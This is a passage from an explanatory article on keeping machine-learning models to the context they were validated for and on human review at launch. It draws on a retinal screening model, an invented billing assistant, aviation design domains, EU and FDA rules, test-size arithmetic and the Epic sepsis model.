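# Restricting a trained model to its intended context, and human review at launch

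## What it means to keep a model to its intended context

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers test a model before release on a particular set of cases, such as certain patients, a certain kind of photograph, or certain questions. The score is evidence about how the model handles similar cases, but weak evidence about anything else. The model's output may not show whether an input resembles the test cases, because an ordinary model returns an answer for whatever it receives. For example, a program that sorts eye photographs into five grades of disease will also grade a photograph of a teapot, and may assign that grade a high probability.

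A model's intended context is the task, inputs, users, setting and permitted actions for which someone has validated it, meaning they tested it and found it good enough. Keeping the model to that context requires stating the limits and enforcing them once the model is running. In a companion practice, human review at launch, people check the model's work during its first period of real use. The developer, who makes the model, and the deployer, who puts it to use, share the job. When they are different organisations, the people who know what the tests covered may have no say in what the model is later used for.

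### Two examples

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Suppose a clinic uses a model to decide whether a photograph of the back of a patient's eye shows enough disease to send the patient to a specialist. The developer has tested the model on photographs from one type of camera. In a similar real case, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, authorised a system called IDx-DR in 2018 for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The decision names a single camera, the Topcon NW400.

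In the other example, which is invented, a telephone company puts a general language model behind the chat window on its website. The assistant answers questions about bills and can issue refunds of up to $50 through the payment system. Because it can issue refunds, it is an agent, meaning a model that carries out actions through tools. The company has tested it on thousands of past billing conversations. The underlying model can also write poems and answer questions about a rash, but the company hasn't tested it on those tasks.

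### What a test result covers

To build the retinal model, the developer collects photographs that specialists have graded and sets a smaller share of them aside. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the specialists' grades on the rest. The developer then validates the finished model by running it on photographs it did not train on. (Machine-learning papers also use "validation" for a tuning step during training, but here it has its engineering sense of showing that something is fit for its use.) Developers usually summarize the result with sensitivity, the share of diseased cases the model flags, and specificity, the share of disease-free cases it clears. If both sets of photographs came from the same pool, a good score shows that the model works well on new photographs from that pool.

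A model's test results on one collection of data may show little about how it will perform on another. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on APTOS, a public collection of retinal photographs, and ran it unchanged on another collection, Messidor-2. On held-back APTOS photographs, the model caught 127 of 137 cases that needed referral, a sensitivity of 92.7%. On Messidor-2, it caught 160 of 457, or 35.0%. Specificity hardly changed. The model graded 86.4% of the Messidor-2 photographs as free of disease, when the true share was 58.3%.

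The probability cut-off that best separated cases from non-cases was 0.187 on APTOS and 0.007 on Messidor-2, so the model was assigning tiny probabilities of disease to many diseased eyes rather than narrowly missing them. The team also trained the same design four times from different random starting points. All four versions scored almost alike on APTOS, but their sensitivity on Messidor-2 ranged from 16.0% to 35.0%, so a developer with only the APTOS test could not have told which versions would do better on Messidor-2.

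Boumeshed and colleagues' result comes from one compact academic model and one pair of collections. The collections differ in cameras, in patients and possibly in how the graders applied the scale, and the study did not separate these causes. Other studies found much smaller effects from a change of camera. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation*, photographed the same 367 patients with a desktop Topcon NW400 and a portable camera. Their model, trained on desktop photographs, was right on 77.8% of the Topcon images and 75.9% of the portable ones, a gap well within the statistical uncertainty. The portable camera's maker is among the authors' affiliations, and the comparison covers only the 555 of 732 image pairs that were gradable from both cameras. For another retinal system, *Assessment of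 Correlation Between Diabetic Retinopathy and Metabolic Biomarkers Using Artificial Intelligence* gives a sensitivity of about 95% on two desktop cameras and 90% on a third camera. A new camera may therefore make no difference or lower sensitivity by about five points, but Boumeshed and colleagues' result shows that a new source of images, camera included, can make a model much less useful. The developer can find out how large the effect is only by testing the model on the new images.

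The general name for the problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it meets in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US scientific advisory body, compares use with the training data instead, which comes to much the same when training and test data share a source. It lists three causes, and the billing assistant could suffer from each:

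- The data leave part of the real conditions uncovered. Perhaps nobody collected conversations about accounts that several family members share.
- The data come from a simulation. Staff who pose as angry customers do not write quite as angry customers do.
- The mix of cases changes. Training tends to buy a low overall error rate with worse performance on rare cases, so errors rise when the rare cases become common. The National Academies' instance is a medical imaging system that moves from a university hospital to one with many military veterans or rural patients. For the assistant, a price rise could turn disputed charges from an occasional topic into the main one.

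In the last case, each message may look ordinary on its own. An out-of-distribution input, by contrast, is an individual input of a kind that the training and test data did not represent, such as a scanned print of a retina or a customer's question about the dose of a medicine. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) treats detecting such inputs as part of showing that an autonomous system is safe. The National Academies point out that a system working in the open world will encounter new objects or new diseases even within the conditions its designers planned for. For example, a photograph can meet all of the retinal model's instructions and still show something absent from the training photographs.

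Even the format of a test can change how safe a language model appears. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats, and warns against relying on multiple-choice questions alone. A good mark on a quiz about refund policy is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant will behave in an open conversation where it can pay out money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, describes a wider gap of the same sort. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

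### The parts of a context

The instruction "Only use the model where it was tested" is too vague to follow until someone breaks the context into parts. Most of the middle column below comes from Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, the maker's label for IDx-DR, which is now called LumineticsCore. The right-hand column shows what the telephone company might write.

| Part of the context | Retinal model | Billing assistant |
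|---|---|---|
| Task | Detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy, and no other disease | Answer questions about bills |
| Inputs | Sharp colour photographs from one camera model, of adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier retinopathy diagnosis | Typed messages in English about the customer's own account |
| Users | Health care providers | Private customers, not businesses |
| Setting | Primary care clinics | The company's website, in hours when staff are on duty |
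| Permitted actions | Report disease, no disease, or no result | Read the account; refund up to $50 |

Limits on a model's inputs cover whom the data describe and how the data are processed, as well as the file format. The LumineticsCore label excludes pregnant patients, patients who report blurred vision or floaters, and anyone with a history of retinal surgery, although their photographs might look ordinary to clinic staff. When Boumeshed and colleagues left out one contrast-enhancement step before grading the Messidor-2 photographs, the same model's sensitivity on the same eyes dropped from 35.0% to 21.9%.

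The setting is the part of a model's context that developers can most easily overlook, because it never appears in a data file. In the trial behind the FDA's decision, 33 of 892 participants got no usable result from the software, according to the agency summary reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that a different retinal system rejected between 8% and 39% of images for low quality during community screening in Thailand, where clinics struggled with poor lighting and weak internet connections. The figures are not directly comparable because the systems and their quality thresholds differ, but they suggest that a model can stay accurate in a clinic and still fail to produce a usable result for many patients.

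The harm an error does depends on which actions the model is permitted to take. If the assistant misreads a bill, the clerk loses a minute when it can only draft a reply for the clerk to review, but the company sends out money in error when it has access to the payment system.

### Limits on paper, in the system and through people

A limit on paper is an instruction, such as the camera named on the LumineticsCore label, or a contract term, such as the telephone company's promise to its supplier not to use the assistant for debt collection. Such limits are easy to write and can express nearly any restriction, but they work only if somebody reads and obeys them. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) quotes the published description of Falcon-180B, a large language model that anyone can download. Its list of out-of-scope uses includes "Production use without adequate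 assessment of risks and mitigation". This makes the deployer responsible for the assessment but does not prevent a deployer from skipping it.

A system limit is a check or a permission that operates whether or not anyone has read the instructions. The payment system can refuse any refund above $50, whatever the language model writes. IDx-DR's software assesses image quality, and if the photographs are too poor, it returns advice on retaking them instead of a finding. System limits enforce only what someone has turned into a check, so a sharpness test alone would not stop a sharp photograph from the wrong camera.

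The remaining kind of limit is human approval and supervision. Human in the loop means that a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect, as when a clerk confirms each refund. Human on the loop means that the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person watches it and can step in. Refunds go out at once, and a supervisor who sees an odd run of them can switch the function off. The difference matters most for actions that are hard to undo, because the supervisor may see a bad refund only after the customer has spent it. Real arrangements are often less clear than these two terms imply. Under the LumineticsCore label, for example, physicians should review results and advise patients about referral, which counts as human in the loop only if no referral goes out until the physician has reviewed the result.

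IDx-DR combines all three kinds. Its label restricts which camera and patients it can be used with, its software withholds a finding when the images are poor, and the operators in its trial, none of whom had photographed an eye before, took a four-hour course on how to get a usable picture. The label also tells the clinic to retest the patient or refer them to an eye-care provider when the software gives no result. This instruction matters because declining a case protects the patient only if someone follows up.

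### Why the limit and the review belong together

Confining a model to the context it was tested in keeps its test results relevant, but the model can still make errors. In its trial, with the specified camera and patients, IDx-DR missed 25 of 198 people who had the disease. A developer also cannot fully test the limit in advance. The National Academies conclude that checks for unfamiliar inputs rely on the developer's data varying in all the ways that future inputs will, which nobody can verify before deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise holds that developers cannot anticipate every failure through testing before release, given the variety of uses.

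At launch, people review the model's work on real cases while those cases are few, so they may catch errors that no test contained before those errors do much harm. Reviewers are far from certain to catch them, however, and review would be much less useful if the model were not kept to its intended context. A clerk who checks an assistant's billing answers knows what a correct one looks like, but has no such standard if the assistant also gives advice on medicines and tenancy law, and no test results show how often to expect a mistake there.

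Tight limits can also harm patients. If the retinal model would have worked nearly as well on a portable camera, as Joseph and colleagues' figures suggest some models do, then a one-camera rule denies screening to patients in places that have only the portable one. That is a reason to test the second camera, but not to use it untested, since the clinic cannot tell from the outputs whether its model behaves like Joseph and colleagues' or like Boumeshed and colleagues'.

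### Origins

Both the idea of an intended context and its vocabulary began outside machine learning. Medical-device regulators have long authorised products for a stated use rather than in general, and the FDA did the same for a learned model in its decision on IDx-DR. Builders of automated vehicles contributed the operational design domain, a list of the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The National Academies give the example of a driving system meant only for freeways, in daylight and good weather. Road-vehicle engineers usually build up such a domain from driving scenarios. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) applied the concept to aviation and defined the domain through the data instead. For machine-learning models in general, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues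 (2018; presented at a conference in January 2019) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. This is a document of one or two pages that accompanies a released model and states its intended uses, its intended users and the uses that are out of scope. They took the out-of-scope entry from warning labels on food and toys, and they conceded that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. One of their two sample cards, for a model that scores online comments for toxicity, lists support for human moderators among the intended uses and adds: "Not intended for fully automated moderation."

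## Writing the context down and testing the model inside it

A first description of a model is usually too loose to test. "The model helps clinics find diabetic eye disease" doesn't specify which clinics and patients, what counts as disease, or what a clinic will do with the answer. Two testers could each choose cases that fit the sentence and get very different scores.

### From a purpose to a specification

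The developer of the retinal model can start from the decision its output will affect, which is whether to send a patient to an eye specialist. The model's task is then to classify each patient as having or not having disease serious enough to refer. The test therefore needs an answer key, a method for deciding which patients truly have such disease. This could be the majority grade of three specialists who have not seen the model's output.

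A person or a program should be able to check every other condition before anyone acts on the result. "Good photographs" doesn't qualify, because two nurses may disagree about which photographs are good. The specification below takes several limits from the LumineticsCore label and adds invented details where a clinic would need them.

| Condition | Limit | Who or what checks it | If the condition fails |
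|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Topcon NW400, with no editing of the photographs afterwards | Software reads the camera model from the image file | No result; staff retake the photographs |
| Image quality | At least 0.8 from the quality program, within three attempts | Software | No result; an eye-care provider examines the patient |
| Age | 22 or older | Software reads the date of birth | The software does not open the case |
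| Diagnosis | Diabetes on record, no earlier retinopathy | Nurse reads the record | An eye-care provider examines the patient |
| Exclusions | Pregnancy, blurred vision, floaters, earlier retinal surgery | Nurse asks the patient | An eye-care provider examines the patient |
| Clinic | Primary care, with an operator who has finished the training course | Clinic manager, every month | The clinic stops screening |
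| Action on the result | A physician reads it the same day and books the specialist if it is positive | Clinic manager compares results with bookings | The manager calls the patient |

The exclusions are the weakest row, because they depend on a nurse asking and a patient remembering.

The developer still has to say how well the model must perform under these conditions. For example, the developer could require that, among patients who meet the condition in every row, the model misses no more than 15% of those with the disease, and that the test shows this with 95% confidence. A tester could then determine whether the model fails, which wasn't possible with the original sentence.

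Limits on language are harder to put into numbers. The telephone company could ask two employees to sort the same 200 customer messages by whether they are about the customer's own bill. If the employees disagree on 40 of them, the company needs to refine the definition before testing the assistant against it.

### Operational design domains in aviation and driving

Vehicle and aircraft engineers have done much of the work of writing such conditions down. In SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving, the definition of an operational design domain covers weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that such definitions rest on unclear terms, and that people have invented many other terms because there is no separate one for the operational domain.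 Aviation engineers do use separate terms. The operational domain covers all the foreseeable conditions in which the whole product must work, and each part of the product, including a learned one, has its own design domain.

In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues describe a drone carrying a model that looks for people on a landing pad. They limited the model to altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll within 10 degrees of level, because they had recorded the training images under those conditions. From higher up, people would look too small, and from lower down too large. The drone can measure whether it is within each limit, and the team could translate the list into a program that checks flight logs automatically. They note that time of day and image brightness also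 belong on the list, though they left both out of the demonstration. They also point out that some limits are easy to write but hard to measure. For example, a road specification can exclude cobblestones, but a sensor may struggle to tell them from concrete.

Kaakai and colleagues show how a written domain can be wrong. In their example, a learned function for take-off has a specification that covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 at take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them or they missed a requirement and will find out in operation. The data also contain too few take-offs from below sea level, so the designers restrict the model to altitudes of zero feet and above. The model's domain is then smaller than that of the function it serves,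 and the software around the model must handle take-offs from below sea level.

They also name two kinds of data that a list of limits can fail to exclude. A "novelty" should fall outside the domain but satisfies every written limit because the list lacks a parameter. If the retinal specification did not mention earlier surgery, a photograph of an operated eye would be a novelty. An "inlier" is a faulty value that falls within the permitted range, for example after somebody mixes up units. At the clinic, a mistyped birth year that records a child as a 30-year-old would be an inlier.

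Developers can find missing parameters by collecting scenarios from people who know the work. For a model that detects flying objects, *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) starts from scenarios supplied by domain experts. Each one covers the environmental conditions, moving objects such as drones and birds, background elements such as the landscape and the sun, and the attributes of all these, including the sun's position. A developer who writes the list from memory might well leave out the sun. Even experts can have trouble agreeing. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, studied an automotive supplier and reported difficulties in defining the context for learned perception functions, in an industry where many organisations share the development.

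### The domain the model has learned

These lists use categories that people find natural, such as altitude, age or rain. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that a learned model does not divide up the world in this way. They point out that an image model works on arrays of numbers, so the limits of what it handles well may be where no person would expect them. In one of their examples, an object detector classified a painted wall as a bus. A model may handle fog and rain well, though they are hard for human drivers, and fail on a scene that any driver would find easy.

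On this view, tightening the written domain and gathering more data for it will fix some problems, but the cost may be disproportionate and engineers may gain false confidence. Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers first write the human description of the domain, use it to design the model, and then test the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works. Gaps between the two descriptions show where the system needs other safeguards. Engineers would retrain the model only if a gap is dangerous and no other measure handles it better.

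Their position paper includes no experiment, and they say they are unsure how feasible the probing is. But Boumeshed and colleagues' retinal results fit the argument. A single written specification would have described all four of their trained versions equally well, yet those versions differed widely on a second collection of photographs. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) similarly treats the design domain as a property that all software has, whether or not anyone wrote it down, and one that can be hard to determine in advance when the software learns. A developer can already act on this by testing in finer steps than the specification contains. For the retinal model, that could mean varying the brightness, compression and contrast of photographs that already satisfy every row of the table, and adding a limit wherever the score falls.

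### Intended purpose and intended use in law

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider (roughly, the developer) intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The instructions for use, the technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials and statements" all help define that purpose, so advertising can widen it beyond the intended context. If the developer claims in a brochure that the retinal model works with any camera, that claim becomes part of the intended purpose, even though the developer has tested only one camera.

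Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This could plausibly include a clinic borrowing a portable camera for a week after its Topcon breaks down. So the developer has to consider likely departures from the specification as well as use within it.

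Article 13 requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for use. These must state the intended purpose, the accuracy that the provider tested and the deployer can expect, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy or create risks. They must also describe the human oversight measures and, where appropriate, give performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. Most of the table above would fit under these headings.

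The definitions have applied since February 2025, but an amending regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and credit assessment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review names medical devices among these products, so the retinal model would probably fall into this group. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) adds that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards. Providers that follow the published standards will be presumed to comply.

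In the US, FDA rules define a device's intended use through the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for its labelling. Label claims, advertising, spoken statements and the product's design can all be evidence of that intent. The FDA also uses a narrower term, indications for use, for the condition a device diagnoses or treats and the patients it is for. The intended use of IDx-DR is detecting retinopathy, and its indications restrict it to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A major change to the intended use generally requires a new FDA review, with evidence for the new use.

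### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 cases that satisfy the specification, and the model gets all of them right. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

Call the true failure rate p. If the cases are independent of each other, the chance that the model handles one case correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n cases in a row correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

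(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes all 1,000 test cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. But if only 50 of the 1,000 cases come from patients over 80, the bound for that group is 3/50, or about 6%, which is twenty times the bound for all patients together.

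The same arithmetic shows how large a test has to be. To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of diseased patients over 80, a developer must test it on about 300 such patients without a miss. Healthy patients don't count, because the model cannot miss a disease in them. If one patient in ten has the disease, the developer must examine about 3,000 people in that age group. A single miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

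In its trial, IDx-DR missed 25 of 198 diseased patients, or 12.6%. The 95% upper bound on that miss rate is about 17%, so the trial would not have met the invented requirement of confidence that the rate is below 15%.

All of this holds only for independent cases. Photographs of both eyes of 500 patients contain less information than photographs of one eye from each of 1,000 patients, because a model that fails on one eye is more likely to fail on the other. A thousand billing conversations that staff wrote from 20 templates may provide little more information than 20 conversations. The calculation is also invalid if the developer corrects the model after each failure and reruns the same cases until the model passes them all, because the model has then in effect been trained on the test. The bound applies only to the kinds of cases the developer drew, in the same proportions.

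### When the mix of cases changes

Suppose the retinal model is right on 98% of photographs from camera A and 80% of those from camera B. If 95% of the test photographs come from camera A, its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80% = 97.1%.

A year later more clinics have bought camera B, and only 40% of photographs come from camera A. The accuracy is now

0.40 × 98% + 0.60 × 80% = 87.2%.

The share of errors has risen from 2.9% to 12.8%, even though the model is unchanged and gives each photograph the same answer as it would have before. The 97.1% accuracy figure was never correct for a clinic that owned camera B from the start.

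If a developer reports accuracy for each camera, each deployer can calculate the overall accuracy for its own mix. But the estimate for the less common camera will rest on a smaller sample. In a test of 1,000 photographs with a 95/5 mix, only 50 come from camera B, and 40 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 67% to 89%. At the later mix, overall accuracy could therefore be as low as 79% or as high as 93%, even if the 98% for camera A is exact. The developer can narrow that range by giving camera B a larger share of the test than it has of the current work, or can leave camera B out of the specification.

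### A theoretical bound on error in new conditions

If the developer has photographs from camera B but no specialist has graded them, accuracy there is unknown. Learning theory offers a bound for this situation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved it in *A theory of learning from different domains*. In a simplified form, for any model h from a family of models H,

error of h on B ≤ error of h on A + ½ d(A, B) + λ.

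- The error on A is the familiar one, which the developer measures with graded photographs.
- The term ½ d(A, B) describes how differently the two sources can look to this family of models. Take two models from H and count how often they disagree with each other on photographs from A, then on photographs from B. The term is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair in H can produce. Measuring disagreement requires no grades.
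- λ is the combined error, on A plus on B, of the single model in H that does best on both together. It is small if some one model could serve both cameras well.

The proof compares h with that best joint model. On B, h's error rate is at most the joint model's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on B exceeds their disagreement rate on A by at most ½ d(A, B). On A, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

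In practice, developers can rarely use this bound to certify a model. To calculate λ, a developer needs graded photographs from B, and could use those to measure the model's error on B directly. The middle term is also a problem with large neural networks. If a network can recognise from colour and noise which camera took a photograph, then H contains a pair of models that always agree on A and always disagree on B. The middle term is then close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate above 100%.

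Estimating the middle term from a finite number of photographs also adds a penalty, which grows with the flexibility of the family. Theorists measure that flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. A simple linear model with 99 inputs has a VC dimension of 100. With that dimension and 10,000 photographs from each camera, the penalty in the published theorem is about 1.8, which alone makes the bound useless. Image networks are far more flexible than that linear model.

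The bound still helps a developer think about why a model might fail in a new place. Sometimes the inputs look different, and better image processing or more varied training data may help. If λ is large, the right answer may differ between the two places, and work on the images won't fix that. Part of the dispute over a sepsis model used in hundreds of US hospitals was about what counted as the right answer.

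### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to hospitals, released a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

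In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine, which had not contributed data to its development. They compared the model's scores with what happened later in 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

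Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. Set to alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the septic patients, or 67%. About one alert in eight was correct. Only 183 of the patients it caught, 7% of all those with sepsis, had not received antibiotics in time. For most of the others it caught, doctors learned little from the alert that they had not already acted on.

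According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic objected that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients and had defined sepsis differently. It also complained that they had not acknowledged two other studies of the product. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers agreed that the definitions differed and that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he called a definition based on billing codes alone imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Epic's objections may partly explain the low score, but they are a weaker defence of the product, because a model that works only after local calibration, and only for one definition of the disease, needs both conditions in its specification.

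Timing mattered even more than the definition. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, over a period that includes the earlier study's. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62. They then excluded every score made after a doctor had ordered a relevant test or treatment, and the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model used antibiotic orders among its inputs, so part of its apparent skill came from doctors who had already suspected sepsis. A specification to "predict sepsis" is therefore incomplete unless it also states by when the model must do so and before which human decision.

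Results also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the first version of Epic's sepsis model and obtained an AUROC of 0.65. Two of the three come from Michigan, but the third covers nine other hospitals, where the figure ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lower at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. By contrast, Epic's index of general deterioration reached 0.79 in seven outside studies, against 0.80 in the company's own. A vendor's figure is therefore not always too high, but a hospital can't tell from the figure alone whether it is.

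Epic released a second version in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on signs of infection and organ failure. The new version also lets each hospital train the model further on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest outside test so far, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems after the new model went live. The new model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. Since all four systems had trained the model locally, the study cannot separate the effect of local training from that of the new design. The comparison also favours the new version somewhat, because the study scored both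 versions by the definition the new one was trained on.

The four health systems still got quite different tools, as the table shows. The researchers set the alert threshold at each so that the model would catch 60% of the septic patients in the study.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Septic patients left out for lack of a reliable early score |
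|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The last column comes from a limit that Epic recommends. The score is unreliable in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the share of septic patients the model caught at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. The speed of a hospital's laboratory is therefore part of the model's context, though few people would think to write it down.

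Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version before clinicians at Mass General Brigham could see it. The health system trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from 2023, and in 2024 the software stored scores for 198,494 new encounters without showing them to anyone. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis the researchers used to judge the predictions.

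The middle figure, for Sepsis-3, reflects the same effect as in the camera example. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits by people who then went home, and very few of these people had sepsis. Among the 43,247 patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The overall figure of 0.89 is probably higher largely because very ill inpatients are easy to distinguish from people well enough to leave. A hospital that wants alerts for its wards should write "admitted patients" into the specification and judge the model by its results on them.

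## Checking at run time whether an input belongs to the context

A written specification limits a model only if something compares each input with it. For a model that classifies images or sensor readings, this is usually a gate, a program that decides whether the model may answer. (General language models accept almost any text, so developers limit them largely through refusals.)

### Rules and quality checks

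The simplest gate applies rules to facts that arrive with the input, such as the camera model and date of birth in the retinal specification. Such a rule always gives the same answer for the same input, and an auditor can read it. The gate also needs a policy for missing data. If a program strips the camera model from a photograph during export, the gate should withhold a result because it can't confirm which camera took the picture.

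Rules can also reserve some cases for people. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a British study in which a Google model replaced the second of two human readers for most mammograms. About 8.7% of cases, including those with breast implants, still needed two human readers. The researchers estimated that this arrangement would cut human readings by 46%, compared with 50% if the model read every case.

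A quality check measures properties of the image itself, such as focus and brightness. The developer has to decide what happens to a poor photograph. The smartphone system in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* prompts the technician to retake it but still grades every image. The check therefore protects the patient only if the technician follows the prompt. The researchers didn't use the prompts in their study, so the results don't show how often a second attempt succeeds.

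### A strict gate in Thai clinics

Withholding a result protects the model's accuracy but can burden patients. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were using a retinal model from Google. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to ten weeks for a result, while the model could in principle return one in under ten minutes.

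The system's gate rejected more than a fifth of the images. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set the gate to require similar quality, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted. Editing is worrying because an edited image may pass the gate while differing from anything in the model's tests.

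The internet connection caused further delays. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. A nurse said patients at one clinic had been waiting since 6 a.m. and staff could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

The gate may have been right to reject images despite the nurses' frustration. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a study of 29,943 images from Thai screening, the human grader, the algorithm or both judged 4,595 images ungradable. Specialists reviewed a sample of the disagreements and agreed with the algorithm in 70.9% of cases. Other studies also found high rejection rates. *Validation of an Automated Screening System for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports 11.6% across ten primary care centres, and *Influence of Different Types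 of Retinal Cameras* reports 20.9% across eight types of camera.

It would be unsafe to send patients with rejected photographs home. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* explains that programmes typically refer these patients because about half have significant eye disease. But the same study found that human readers called anywhere from 3% to 27% of images ungradable, so there is no agreed standard for a run-time check to match.

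Much of the harm in Thailand came from the fallback, a trip to another clinic. Better lighting, or a specialist reviewing rejected photographs remotely, would have reduced that harm without letting the model grade poor images. In a prospective Thai trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, regional retina specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure. Even so, 2,412 of the 7,651 patients (31.5%) needed a referral, for reasons that included disease, low vision and ungradable images. A clinic therefore has to plan for more referrals than the disease alone would cause.

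### Scoring how unusual an input is

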